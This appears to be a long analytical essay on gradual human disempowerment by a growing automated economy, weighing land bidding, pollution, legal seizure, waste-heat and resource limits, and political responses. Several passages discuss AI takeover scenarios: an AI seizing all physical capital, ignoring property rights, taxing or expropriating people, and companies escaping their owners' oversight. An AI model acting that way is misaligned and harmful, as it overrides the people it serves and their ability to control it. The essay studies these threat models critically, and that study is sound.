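| 1 | $20 | $1.10 | 82 units |
| 2 | $40 | $1.30 | 69 units |
| 3 | $80 | $1.70 | 53 units |
| 4 | $160 | $2.50 | 36 units |
| 5 | $320 | $4.10 | 22 units |

After five years the rent is 4.1 times higher, and people get 22 units instead of 90. After ten years they would get less than one. This happens because the landlords rent to whoever pays the most. Nobody has broken a law or a contract, and no company wanted people to go hungry.

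Real households would give up other things before they gave up food, so they would spend more than $90 as rents rose. But they would have to match the companies' $320 to get even half the land in year five. If they kept all 90 units, the companies would be spending their $320 on the remaining 10, so rent would rise to $32 a unit and the households would owe $2,880.

People would keep their 90 units if their spending also doubled every year, or if the supply grew to 410 units by year five. Extra supply is more plausible for energy than for farmland, because companies can build power stations.

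### Why owning the land protects people

Now suppose people own all 100 units. They can farm 90 themselves and rent out the other 10. In year five the companies pay $320 for those 10 units. The high rent doesn't hurt the owners, because they pay no rent on the land they farm, and the companies get only the land the owners choose to rent out.

An income fixed in money gives no such protection. In the table, $90 pays for 90 units at the start and only 22 after five years. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) similarly argue that a universal basic income fixed in money would quickly become irrelevant in a growing economy, so governments would have to link it to something that grows, such as total output or the total capital stock.

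Growiec and colleagues also discuss universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital, including computers and robots. The payments grow automatically with the capital stock. They think people shouldn't be able to sell or accumulate their holdings, because the scheme would then stop reducing inequality. If sales were allowed, a family that had run out of food might sell its claim for a few months' groceries. Even a claim that nobody can sell protects people's access to land only if the payments keep up with rents, whereas a family that owns its farm doesn't have to pay rent.

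Taxes could still force that family to sell. If a farm is worth $100,000 and the yearly tax is 1% of its value, a tenfold rise in land prices would raise the bill from $1,000 to $10,000. Economists often favour taxing land because owners can't move it abroad and a tax doesn't reduce the supply. The government could keep the tax and protect the family by dividing the revenue equally among people. A family with an average amount of land would then get back more than it paid, because companies would be paying the tax too.

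Which people own the land also matters. Suppose a tenth of the population owns all of it and keeps 9 units for its own food. In year five, everyone else has $81 to spend on the remaining 91 units, while the companies have $320, so everyone else gets about 18 units, down from 81. People still own all the land, and the owners are rich, but most of the population may be starving.

Whether a shrinking share of total wealth is dangerous also depends on what a person already owns. In the earlier savings example, someone who spent half their income became 100 times richer while the economy grew 10,000-fold. That person can buy far more of anything factories can keep making, such as shirts. But if land prices rise as fast as total wealth, they can afford only a hundredth of the land they could before. If they already owned a farm and never sold it, they would still have the whole farm.

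Natural resources account for less than 5% of income, a share that has historically been rather flat, according to Trammell and Patel, whom Growiec and colleagues cite. In a country with an average income of $50,000, dividing all the income from natural resources equally would give each person less than $2,500 a year. The share would rise if companies bid up the price of land and energy, so owning those resources would become more valuable as people came to need the protection that ownership offers.

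### Damaging air that nobody owns

Companies can make a resource useless to people without buying it. Suppose an automated smelter saves $1 million a year by releasing fumes that cause $3 million of illness among 30,000 neighbours, or $100 each. If the neighbours have a legal right to clean air, the smelter would have to pay them at least $3 million for permission to pollute, so it would install filters instead.

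If the smelter has the right to pollute, the neighbours could offer it slightly more than $1 million to stop. That would cost them about $34 each and save them $100. But 30,000 people have to agree on who pays, and each of them is better off if the others pay. The fumes may continue even though everyone could gain from a deal.

Automation removes one existing restraint on air pollution, because a smelter without workers has nobody inside who gets ill, complains or refuses to come in. Wealth gives the neighbours little protection, because landowners can't fence off the air above their land.

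An enforced charge at least as large as the damage would solve the problem, as the fines did in the chemical company example. Governments would have to limit total pollution as well as pollution from each factory. If every factory halves its emissions while the number of factories grows tenfold, total emissions rise fivefold. With a fixed number of pollution permits, growth would raise the price of a permit instead of total emissions.

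### Taking property by force or by law

People can rely on ownership only while someone enforces it. Growiec and colleagues mention that sufficiently capable AI might disregard human property rights and capture all physical capital. This capture could be violent, as with the drones in Critch's version 1d, but a legislature could also take a resource away from people without violence.

Suppose a river carries 60 units of water in a dry year. Farmers have the oldest claim and get the first 50 units, which leaves 10 for factories. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies then passes a law that gives factories the first 40 units for cooling. The farmers keep their permits but get only 20 units, too little to water most of their crops.

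Compensation might not fully undo the harm. If the price of water doubles every year and the government pays last year's price, the farmers can buy back only half of the water they lost.

People who need the water can block this only if they keep enough control over courts, police and lawmakers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, assumes they will. It considers the objection that AI-run corporations would accumulate resources and might come to control much of the economy. It proposes redistributing income and relying on politics, because it expects people to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This would protect the farmers as long as voters could still get such laws passed and the companies obeyed them.

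### Ending production for people

People can also lose access to a resource that is still plentiful. Suppose the power line to a rural district costs $1 million a year to maintain, however many homes it serves. With 1,000 households connected, each pays $1,000 a year. If no household can pay more than $1,500, the line can't cover its costs once fewer than 667 households are connected.

Now suppose 400 households lose their incomes and disconnect. The other 600 can pay $900,000 between them, which isn't enough, so the company closes the line. A nearby power station may be producing more electricity than ever for automated factories, but nobody in the district can use it.

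In the earlier bread example, production stopped because people couldn't pay. Here, 600 households that can still pay also lose their electricity, because they relied on their neighbours to share the cost. Food production could fail in the same way. A family might own fertile land and still go hungry if nobody makes spare parts for its tractor any more.

This loss is relatively easy to prevent if people have some money and enough time. A subsidy of $100,000 a year would keep the line open, or the households could buy solar panels. The danger is greater if companies abandon many products at once, since farmers need at least a season to grow a new crop and people need to eat in the meantime.

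### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Critch's ending requires some combination of these events to affect everyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how this could happen. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to take part. As AI replaces human work and judgment, people could lose influence over all of them without any sudden takeover.

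Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people have a shrinking share of economic power but may still live well. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer get what they need, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy and the supply chains that used to serve them shut down. Kulveit and colleagues also note that people's property can be seized.

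If people in the land example need 40 units to feed themselves, relative disempowerment begins in the first year and absolute disempowerment in the fourth. Before the fourth year, living standards may show little sign of the danger, especially if other goods are getting cheaper.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, objects that people's loss of wages doesn't explain why AI systems would end up with the money. Income from machines goes to their owners, who by default are people. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from new copies might drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems. If it didn't, governments could tax the wages and give the money to people.

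This is a serious problem for the land example. The companies that spend $320 in year five have human owners, who could take some of that money as dividends and rent land for food. People lose the land only if the companies keep the money, because their software has drifted or because paying dividends would put them at a competitive disadvantage, or if the owners are a small group that doesn't help anyone else. According to the notes, that last outcome is much more likely than one in which everybody loses power. If the technical problem of alignment is solved, the notes estimate that the disempowerment of all humans is roughly a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

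Companies' incentive to harm people, such as by emitting a lot of pollution or no longer making food, varies a great deal in strength between the examples here. Keeping the power line open costs only $100,000 a year, which a government or a few wealthy owners could easily pay. Reserving 90 units of farmland for people doesn't limit the companies at first, but by year five it leaves them with 10 units instead of 78, so they would have much more reason to oppose it.

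In the discussion that followed, defenders of the paper replied that property depends on the state enforcing it. Workers who lose their savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses a pension may have nothing left. They added that people may have little control over money collected in their name. For example, the British tax authority collects revenue in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it.

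The critic answered that property already depends entirely on the state. That may be true, but seizure would do more damage once people had no wages to fall back on, even if it were no more likely than today.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out resistance. In their scenario, feedback only makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening and act on it, sometimes before the harm arrives. In a bank run, customers who believe a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expected to be priced out of farmland might demand a ban on selling it to automated companies before food became scarce.

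Such a ban could stop the process in the land example in the first year. But Jedlička also expects major social conflict and doesn't estimate how strong the opposition would be. The criticism therefore shows that more outcomes are possible, but not that people would succeed.

### Two economies on one planet

Growiec and colleagues describe how people might first live alongside a machine economy that no longer serves them. They consider what could happen after transformative AI, which they define as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. Autonomous AI might come to control its own earnings, either because competitive pressure led human managers to hand over control or because the AI took it.

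As long as the AI respects human property, people and AI can both accumulate machines and buildings. The human economy stays relatively stagnant while the AI economy booms, so the human share of the total economy gradually shrinks toward zero. Inequality among people may even fall. In this model, it makes no difference to a country's population whether income goes to an autonomous AI or to foreign owners.

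Growiec and colleagues write that a human economy and an AI economy on a finite planet may come into conflict over energy, land or minerals. The AI might respond by taking over all physical capital and running the global economy without regard for people, whose incomes could fall to zero. They don't calculate when this would happen, and their equations don't include land or energy. They also mention that the AI economy might operate entirely in space, which would avoid the conflict.

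Even while the AI still respected property rights, people who rent their land could be outbid for most of it if the human economy stagnated. People who own enough land wouldn't have this problem, but the AI would have a growing reason to take their land as its own economy boomed.

The choice of tax also matters in a dual economy. Growiec and colleagues report that taxes on consumption may fail if AI uses many resources for purposes other than human consumption. In the land example, the companies' $320 is investment, so a tax on consumer spending would fall only on people. A tax on the companies' capital could raise money to help people pay the higher rents.

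### Why a greedy AI might leave people productive

Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a very powerful AI with no concern for human welfare might have reasons not to take everything. In his example, the AI wants zinc that people own. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI does better by buying the zinc.

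He then supposes that the AI is too powerful to punish but has equally powerful rivals. People can move some of their production to a rival's territory if the local AI takes too much. If the local AI values future income enough, it takes only part of what people make so that they stay.

Next, he removes the rivals. The AI now has what the economist Mancur Olson called an "encompassing interest" in people's output, because anything that makes them less productive leaves less for it to take. Suppose it can take goods worth $100 this year, after which discouraged people produce only $20 a year for it to take. Alternatively, it can tax them $60 every year. If it values a dollar next year at δ (delta) dollars today, taxing is better when

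δ(100 − 20) ≥ 100 − 60

so δ has to be at least 0.5. Thompson expects an AI to be patient enough, since it has no natural lifespan and can make backups of itself. He warns that designing AI systems to care only about the short term could backfire by making theft more attractive. He extends the argument to pollution, which he compares to stealing an environmental resource. A patient AI would keep pollution at a sustainable level to protect people's output.

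His hardest case is an AI with only one opportunity to take anything. People can protect themselves by producing just enough to live on, because the AI can't steal zinc they haven't produced yet. To get more, it has to pay them in advance. Suppose the zinc would be worth $10 to the AI on delivery, and it could get $6 now by ignoring people and doing something else. It pays in advance if it values a dollar on delivery at 60 cents or more today.

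Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people cannot credibly threaten punishment, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

### If people's work is worth little to machines

This argument works only if the AI would have a use for what people produce. Thompson thinks it would, because of comparative advantage. Comparative advantage is also why the robot's owner in the earlier example could gain by paying a slower person for repairs.

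But people also use land, water and energy that machines could use instead. Suppose the AI could still tax people $60 a year, but could make $90 a year by taking their land and using it. Taking everything now gives it $100 this year and $90 in every later year. That is better than $60 a year no matter how patient the AI is, and a more patient AI has more to gain from removing people. Thompson's model excludes this case by assuming that the AI earns less after taking everything than it would from taxing.

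The bidding example shows how an economy could get to this point. Suppose a person needs one unit of land to live and does work worth $2 a year to automated companies. They can support themselves when the rent is $1 but not when it rises to $4.10, even though their work is as useful as before. Grey and Segerie similarly argue that if AI workers multiply faster than physical resources, people may have no comparative advantage worth a subsistence wage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as expecting comparative advantage to keep people relevant in the short term. In the long run, he expects AI to become so effective and cheap that comparative advantage will no longer do this.

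Threatening to stop producing also fails if nobody wants the product. In the zinc example, if the zinc were worth only $5 to the AI, it would take the $6 and ignore people, however patient it was. In Thompson's model, people it ignores can live on what they make for themselves. But on a crowded planet, an AI that didn't want people's zinc might still want to build on their fields.

A production web would also have many companies instead of Thompson's single ruler, so each would have less reason to protect people. Suppose a company gains $1 million by polluting a river, and the damage reduces what automated companies can earn from people by $5 million. A single ruler would bear the whole loss and wouldn't pollute. If 100 companies share the loss equally, the polluter loses only $50,000 and still comes out $950,000 ahead. Moving to another company's territory wouldn't help people if the pollution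 spread there too.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to steal but might do enormous damage as a side effect. He suggests that people could pay it to do less damage, and that greater harm would give them more reason to find a way to pay. They would still need something to pay with. If the AI doesn't want their work, people who own more land than they need to live on could lease it the rest, and renew the lease each year only if it had kept pollution down. This could work if the AI respects their ownership.

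## How much growth it would take to exhaust each resource

The machine sector would threaten people's land, water and air only if it grew large enough to use them up or spoil them. Critch and Krueger give a general reason to expect this, which they call the human fragility argument. People need oxygen, liquid water, complex food they can digest, tolerable temperatures and air pressure, and surroundings without too much radiation or poison. Machines already work under the sea, in space and on Mars, so a machine economy could push any of these conditions far outside the range people can survive and keep running.

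Any single change is unlikely to be fatal, but people depend on many conditions. If there were ten, and each had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one would fail would be about 65%. Critch and Krueger compare an Earth transformed by an arbitrary AI system to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable.

That comparison is too pessimistic for a production web. Automated companies would start from the Earth as it is and change only what their production used or damaged. They would have no obvious reason to alter the air pressure, for example. Critch and Krueger accept that enough care might keep the Earth habitable, but they don't say how much care that would take, and their argument contains no quantities.

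### Starting from today's data centres

The machine sector of a production web doesn't exist yet, so this calculation starts from data centres as a stand-in. The International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts their electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts (GW). Data centres are not themselves a production web, because they mostly serve human customers and people build and repair them.

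World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). Spread over the year, that is about 19 terawatts (TW), or 19,000 GW, which is roughly 340 times what data centres use. Eight doublings multiply a quantity by 256 and nine multiply it by 512, so data centres would need about 8.4 doublings to use as much energy as the whole world does now. (The comparison is slightly generous, because the 19 TW includes the heat that power stations lose when they make electricity.)

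Sunlight is a much larger source. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre on average, according to NASA's *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget*. Over the Earth's surface of 510 million square kilometres, that comes to about 122,000 TW. One per cent of that is about 1,200 TW, or 64 times the world's present energy supply.

The table shows how long it would take to grow from 55 GW to each level at three speeds. At the levels in the last two rows, waste heat alone would warm the Earth by 6°C and 12°C.

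| Energy use reaches | Power | Doublings | Years if doubling every year | Every two years | Every five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World energy supply in 2025 | 19 TW | 8.4 | 8 | 17 | 42 |
| 1% of absorbed sunlight | 1,200 TW | 14.4 | 14 | 29 | 72 |
| 6°C of warming from waste heat | 10,400 TW | 17.5 | 18 | 35 | 88 |
| 12°C of warming from waste heat | 21,500 TW | 18.6 | 19 | 37 | 93 |

A doubling in five years is close to the present pace of growth in data centres' electricity use. The IEA expects them to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, almost twice as much as in 2025. Their use grew by 17% in 2025, a rate that would double it in 4.4 years. Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* reports slower growth of 12% a year over the five years before 2025. Electricity use by data centres built specifically for AI grew by 50% in 2025, but from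 a smaller base, and the IEA expects this growth to slow to a tripling over five years.

The starting figure matters much less than how fast growth is and whether it continues at all. If the machine sector began with ten times as much energy, because it also ran mines and factories, it would reach every level in the table only 3.3 doublings sooner.

### How fast an automated economy could double

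The earlier two-industry example had no fixed length for each round of production. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, supplies a timescale by applying von Neumann's method to American government data on 402 industries. Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its output about once a year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years.

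The main reason is investment. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. With robots to staff new factories, companies could reinvest nearly everything they produce in growth. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested only half of its output would double every 20 months. After ten years it would be 64 times larger, while one that doubled every year would be about 1,000 times larger. This gap is bigger than the one in the savings examples over the same period, which gives some support to Critch's worry about the early years.

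Binder expects a slower start. The world has few autonomous robots and few spare machine tools to build them with, so total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two. An economy that burned no fossil fuels would take closer to two years per doubling, at today's production costs. Oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold, but Binder thinks there are enough minerals for an economy far larger than today's.

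All of this assumes AI that can do every job people do at a competitive cost, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. His yearly doubling is also a maximum rate for known technology in the early stages, when land and materials are still cheap, so it is little guide to how long the tenth or fourteenth doubling would take.

In a podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for much faster growth, with the economy doubling every week, and the limits that natural resources might set. They are researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They describe an "industrial explosion" in three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines replicate without people, and finally factories build things atom by atom. With weekly doublings, the 14.4 doublings in the table would take a little over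 three months, but that pace would require technology that nobody has built.

Output can double without energy use doubling. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Total energy use still rose because more people used AI, and for harder tasks. Steelmaking and earthmoving have less room for such savings because melting iron and lifting rock require a minimum amount of energy.

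### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat. Astrobiologists have studied this because it limits how long a growing technological civilization could keep its planet habitable. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) estimates today's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth, which is tiny compared with the effect of greenhouse gases. If energy use reached 1,200 TW, waste heat would be 2.4 watts per square metre.

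A planet warms until it radiates away as much energy as it takes in, and the energy it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Balbi and Lingam's estimate of the warming, with values for the Earth filled in, is

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

where Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre, 288 is the Earth's average temperature in kelvin, and 238 is the sunlight it absorbs. If Q is 2.4, the warming is about 0.7°C.

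This is probably too low. Balbi and Lingam tested their formula on a case where climate simulations had given 0.44 to 0.54°C of warming, and it gave 0.36°C. The formula leaves out effects such as melting ice, which uncovers darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. The warming people have already caused also suggests a higher figure. IGCC's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026), a yearly summary by climate scientists, reports that human activity now adds 3.10 watts per square metre and had warmed the planet by 1.37°C by 2025. At the same ratio, 2.4 watts per square metre would cause about 1.1°C of warming, and more as the oceans caught up.

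Another degree would do serious harm to many people without killing everyone. Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which a rapid rise of about 6°C might make biodiversity collapse worldwide. They also cite an estimate that a 12°C rise would make large areas uninhabitable for placental mammals, including people. With a rise of roughly 42°C, the Earth could begin to lose its water to space. By their formula, it would take about 20 watts of waste heat per square metre, or 10,400 TW in total, to cause the 6°C rise. Only three doublings before automated companies reached that level, waste heat would have added less than a degree.

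Balbi and Lingam conclude that energy use growing by about 1% a year would end habitable conditions within about 1,000 years. If the world's energy use doubled every year from its present 19 TW, it would take nine years to reach the level that causes 6°C of warming.

The amount of heating depends partly on the energy source. Coal, gas and nuclear plants release energy that would otherwise have stayed in their fuel. Solar panels use sunlight that was arriving anyway, so they warm the planet only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfect panels would cause 30% as much heating as fuel for the same usable energy.

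Real panels do worse than that. Suppose 100 units of sunlight fall on a bright desert that reflects 30. A panel on the same spot reflects 10 and turns 20 into electricity. The panel absorbs 20 more units than the sand did, so the planet gains one unit of heat for each unit of electricity. A fuel-burning power station that is 40% efficient releases 50 units of heat to supply the same 20 units of electricity. Solar power in the desert still heats the planet less than half as much, and over dark water it might add almost no heat.

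### Land for solar power

Solar power needs far more land than reactors do. According to NASA's figures, the Earth's surface absorbs about 163 watts of sunlight per square metre. If panels turn a fifth of that into electricity and cover half the ground in a solar farm, the farm produces about 16 watts per square metre.

Today's data centres would then need 3,400 square kilometres of solar farms, a square less than 60 kilometres on each side. Supplying 19 TW would take about 1.2 million square kilometres, equal to about 7% of the world's roughly 16 million square kilometres of cropland. Solar farms as large as all that cropland would produce about 260 TW, 12.2 doublings from the power today's data centres use. Producing 1,200 TW would take about half of all the land on Earth.

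Companies could build solar farms in deserts before using cropland. The Sahara covers about 9 million square kilometres and could supply about 150 TW even with only average sunshine. Panels don't need fertile soil and desert land is cheap, so as rents rose, companies would move solar farms to deserts before displacing farmers from good fields. Farmland would be at risk later, or in places where transmission lines cost more than the fields. Companies could also avoid the land shortage by using reactors, but these produce more waste heat per unit of electricity than solar panels.

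Growth on this scale could happen even if machines were still working for people. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use rose in proportion, the world would need 190 TW, and supplying that with solar farms would take three-quarters as much land as crops do. Even a government that served its citizens perfectly would have to decide where to put the solar farms.

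Companies could also reach the land limit while they still needed some people, as in the earlier example of repair work. In Binder's version, people do one task in 20 and production can grow 20-fold. If energy use grew in proportion, the world would use 380 TW, and solar farms supplying that much would cover more land than all cropland does. Companies would have to automate most of the remaining work before they could reach 1,200 TW.

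### Water

Some data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, and each litre that evaporates carries away about 2.4 megajoules of heat. If every data centre got rid of all its heat this way, their 485 terawatt-hours of heat a year would evaporate about 0.7 cubic kilometres of water. Farmers take roughly 2,800 cubic kilometres a year from rivers, lakes and wells, or about 4,000 times as much. Data centres would have to double their heat output 12 times to evaporate that much.

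Power stations that boil water to drive turbines add to this. A station that is 40% efficient gives off 1.5 units of heat for every unit of electricity. If such stations supplied all the electricity and were also cooled by evaporation, the total would rise to about 1.8 cubic kilometres, and the gap would shrink to 10.6 doublings. Both water figures are upper limits, because many data centres and power stations lose much of their heat to the air or the sea, and solar panels and wind turbines need hardly any water.

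Chip factories need very pure water to rinse silicon wafers. They use much less water in total than farms, and they can clean and reuse a good part of it. A large factory can still use as much water as a small city.

In a dry river basin, by contrast, a small number of data centres could use up the spare water. A 1 GW data centre cooled entirely by evaporation would use about 13 million cubic metres of water a year, enough to irrigate roughly 1,300 hectares of crops in a desert. If the basin had 100 million cubic metres a year to spare, eight such data centres would use all of it. A ninth would need either water taken from farmers or another method of cooling.

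Farmers can't grow wheat without fresh water, but automated companies can usually cool their machines with air, seawater or sealed pipes, though this takes some extra electricity or equipment. Companies would therefore drain a basin only if its water cost them less than the alternatives, which depends on who owns the water and what they charge.

### Oxygen, carbon dioxide and pollution

Oxygen is the most alarming item in Critch's ending and the hardest to exhaust. About 10 tonnes of air sit above each square metre of the Earth, and 23% of that weight is oxygen. Over the whole surface, the oxygen comes to about 1.2 million billion tonnes.

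Combustion uses up very little of the atmosphere's oxygen each year. The Energy Institute reports that energy use released 35.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Oxygen makes up 32 of every 44 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so those emissions contain 26 billion tonnes of it. Burning the hydrogen in the fuel uses roughly 40% more, for a total of about 36 billion tonnes. At that rate, the oxygen would last about 32,000 years. People would be in danger sooner, perhaps when half of it had gone, which would take 16,000 years. The air at sea level would then hold as little oxygen as the air at 5,500 metres does now.

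There isn't enough fuel to use up half the oxygen. If there were, it would take 14 years with combustion doubling every year. Burning all the known coal, oil and gas would remove only a few per cent of the oxygen, and the carbon dioxide would do enormous damage first. Using up 1% of the oxygen would release about 11,500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. IGCC estimates that only 130 billion tonnes more can be emitted for an even chance of keeping human-caused warming below 1.5°C.

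Pollution can also make air dangerous without using up the oxygen. Oxygen makes up about 210,000 of every million molecules of air, while a few hundred molecules of carbon monoxide per million can kill people who keep breathing them. Chemical plants and smelters could poison the air around a city long before anyone could measure a fall in the world's oxygen. Most such pollutants wash out of the air or break down, so poisoning the whole atmosphere would take vast, continuous emissions.

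Critch's story therefore doesn't work, at least if the companies use up the oxygen by burning fuel. The story would need only a small change, since heat or pollution could make the Earth just as deadly.

### Which limit comes first

If the machine sector ran on fossil fuels, the climate would be the first global limit. IGCC estimates that at today's rate of about 42 billion tonnes a year, the world would take about 12 years to emit enough carbon dioxide for 1.7°C of warming. If emissions doubled every year, the world would reach that total in the fourth year.

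If companies don't use fossil fuels, the order in which they reach the other limits depends on which ones they are willing to pay to avoid. After about 12 doublings, they would evaporate as much water as farmers use and cover as much land as crops do, but they can get around both limits. Waste heat becomes a serious problem a few doublings later, and nobody can get around it on the Earth's surface. Companies pay rent for land, but nobody charges them for warming the planet, so prices don't do much to limit waste heat. A machine sector could also tolerate several degrees of warming better than people could, so it might have little reason of its own to stop.

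If companies moved industry to deserts, they could leave the best farmland alone, but they would need to bring in water or cool their equipment without it. At sea, they would have unlimited cooling water and plenty of room, but large floating solar farms would shade the water and could harm fisheries. In both places, reactors and factories would still heat the planet.

Only moving industry into space removes the heat problem, because machines there can radiate their heat away from the Earth. But energy beamed back down for use on the ground would warm the planet like any other extra source. If the machine sector doubles every year and moves half its industry into space, the half left on Earth grows back to the original size in one year. If it moves 99%, regrowth takes less than seven years. For people to be safe in the long run, growth on Earth has to stop, and companies would have to accept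 a limit there even while Earth was still the cheapest place to build.

### Why local shortages come sooner

Machines don't spread evenly over the planet's resources, so world totals overstate how much growth some regions could support. Suppose a region has 1% of the world's spare water but attracts 16% of the machine sector. Relative to supply, its demand is 16 times the world's, so it runs short four doublings earlier; if the world had 12 doublings left, the region would have eight.

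Data centres are already concentrated in a few places. The United States, Europe and China account for about 85% of their electricity use, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). Within those regions, they cluster around good grid connections and fast networks. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centres in the United Kingdom could together need 50 GW, which is 5 GW more than the country's present peak demand. Developers won't build all of them, but even half would strain the grid. This could happen even while the world as a whole has plenty of energy.

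Electricity prices show why the same growth can hurt people in one place and not in another. The IEA expects data centres to raise prices where supply is already tight and new power lines and stations take years to build. Where there is spare capacity, a large, steady customer can lower everyone's bills by sharing the fixed costs, much as the households on the rural power line did. Some American developers are avoiding the wait by building their own gas power stations, but the IEA calculates that to make the supply reliable, they need to install 30% to 70% more capacity than they use.

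Communities already oppose some data centres over problems like these, years before any global limit is near. People with money can often get around a local shortage by buying food, water or power from elsewhere, but those who can't afford to could lose what they need while the world still has enough. For them, the relevant number of doublings is how many it would take to reach the limits of their own river or power grid.

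## Why people might not stop it in time

A machine sector that started at the size of today's data centres would need years to threaten everyone's land, water or climate, and people could use that time to shut it down. In Critch's story they fail because they don't see the harm, no board or country wants to stop alone, and people depend on the companies for food, power and water. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others. For example, a government that knows exactly how a company is harming a river might still need that company to run the waterworks.

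### Not seeing the harm

In version 1a, low prices keep customers happy, auditors can't follow the companies' accounts, and American courts judge competition cases mainly by what consumers pay. Critch and Russell use lead in food as an example of a harm that individuals can't easily notice. A single meal contains too little lead to detect, but small amounts gradually damage people's mental health. American regulators test food to prevent this and make grocery stores and pharmacies keep readable records.

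Unreadable accounts would make it hard to tell what a company was trying to do, but people could still measure how much water was left in a river. They are more likely to misjudge how much time they have left. If the machine sector's water use doubles every year, it grows from an eighth of the supply to all of it in three years.

People can also respond to harm before they know who caused it. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies briefly erased more than $1 trillion of the American stock market's value within minutes. Critch and Russell cite it as a harm for which nobody in particular was responsible, but everyone could see prices falling. People reversed the damage afterwards, though refilling an empty aquifer would take much longer.

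Alarm can spread even before any damage is visible. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, when millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. A resignation post by Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew over 110 million views.

People can agree that AI is dangerous without agreeing that the companies selling them cheap food are. A commenter on Critch's *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. The commenter thought it would be harder to get them to agree that they were heading for extinction, and to agree on which policies would prevent it. AI might help with both, and if the decline were gradual, there could be many years to use it.

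### Depending on the companies

Critch and Russell compare people who rely on AI to ants that feed on acacia trees. The ants eventually lose the ability to digest other food, so they have to protect the trees. The comparison is too pessimistic in one way, because people would still be able to eat food from human-run farms. They would lose the farms, equipment and skills, but could rebuild them if they had enough time. The comparison is too optimistic in another way, because an acacia benefits from feeding the ants that guard it, while a production web that no longer needed people would not benefit from feeding them.

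Suppose automated companies supply 80% of a country's food, and people can reopen enough farms every three months to supply another 10%. If the government closed the companies overnight, the country would have a fifth of the food it needed. Closing them only as fast as the farms reopened would take two years, and nobody would have to go hungry. But in those two years, a machine sector that doubled every year would grow to four times its original size, unless the government also stopped it from expanding.

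A government could start by banning new factories, mines and power stations. People depend much more on what the companies already produce than on factories that haven't been built, so a ban would harm them far less than a shutdown. Critch's claim that people can't stop the companies is much more convincing for a shutdown than for a ban on expansion. But the ban would only work if the companies obeyed it and if it came before they were using too many resources.

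### Not wanting to stop alone

The boards that gave up their check-ins did so because each feared losing business to the others. Countries face a similar problem. Suppose ten countries each host a tenth of the automated companies, and each country would suffer 100 units of harm if all the companies kept running. Closing its own companies would do a country 40 units of harm. If all ten countries close theirs, each suffers 40 units of harm but avoids 100. A country that acts alone still suffers 40 but avoids only 10, because the other nine-tenths of the companies keep running.

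A country that regulates its companies avoids less harm if they move abroad. Critch and Russell argue that unless other places adopt privacy laws similar to those in the European Union and California, these laws may determine where harmful algorithms operate without reducing how much they operate.

### Oil and tobacco as precedents

Critch and Russell think people could lose control of an industry they built themselves. Their example is the fossil-fuel industry, which people built but now find very difficult to shut down or even regulate. Critch and Russell blame oil companies' interference with regulators in many countries, and they think tobacco companies caused the same problem for many years. An AI industry could behave similarly but much faster.

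But the two industries have had quite different histories. More than 40% of American adults smoked in the mid-1960s, when the government officially linked smoking to lung cancer, and about a tenth do now. Tobacco companies held off regulators for decades, and many people died in the meantime, but regulation did eventually come. Nobody needed cigarettes to survive, and a country that discouraged smoking got most of the health benefits itself, so it didn't have to wait for its neighbours.

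Fossil fuels are harder to give up because people use them for heating, transport and making fertiliser, and because most of the benefit of one country's cuts goes to other countries. Countries still burn enormous amounts of them decades after scientists began warning governments about carbon dioxide. This suggests that dependence and the fear of acting alone are bigger obstacles than lobbying or hidden evidence, though two industries are too few to be sure.

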